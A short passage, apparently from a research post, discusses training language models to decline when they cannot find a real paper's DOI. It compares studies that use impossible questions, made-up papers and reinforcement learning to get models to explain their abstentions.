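There is some reason for optimism. Wei and colleagues trained on one set of questions, and wrong answers also fell sharply on three other sets. Reporting that a DOI is missing also seems simpler than reporting a flaw in a maths problem.

Training on impossible questions may not teach a model to notice when it doesn't know a real paper's DOI. Training on made-up papers may not either, since Fan and colleagues found that models already decline questions about those more readily than questions about obscure real papers. The useful training examples are probably real papers with few citations, including some that are missing from the search index.

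Most of these experiments reward a fixed phrase such as "I don't know", which doesn't show a reader where the agent looked. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on training data from Song and colleagues to teach a model to follow a refusal with a clarification. But its questions are still maths problems, where the model can explain what is missing by rereading the question, while an agent that can't find a paper has to describe its searches.
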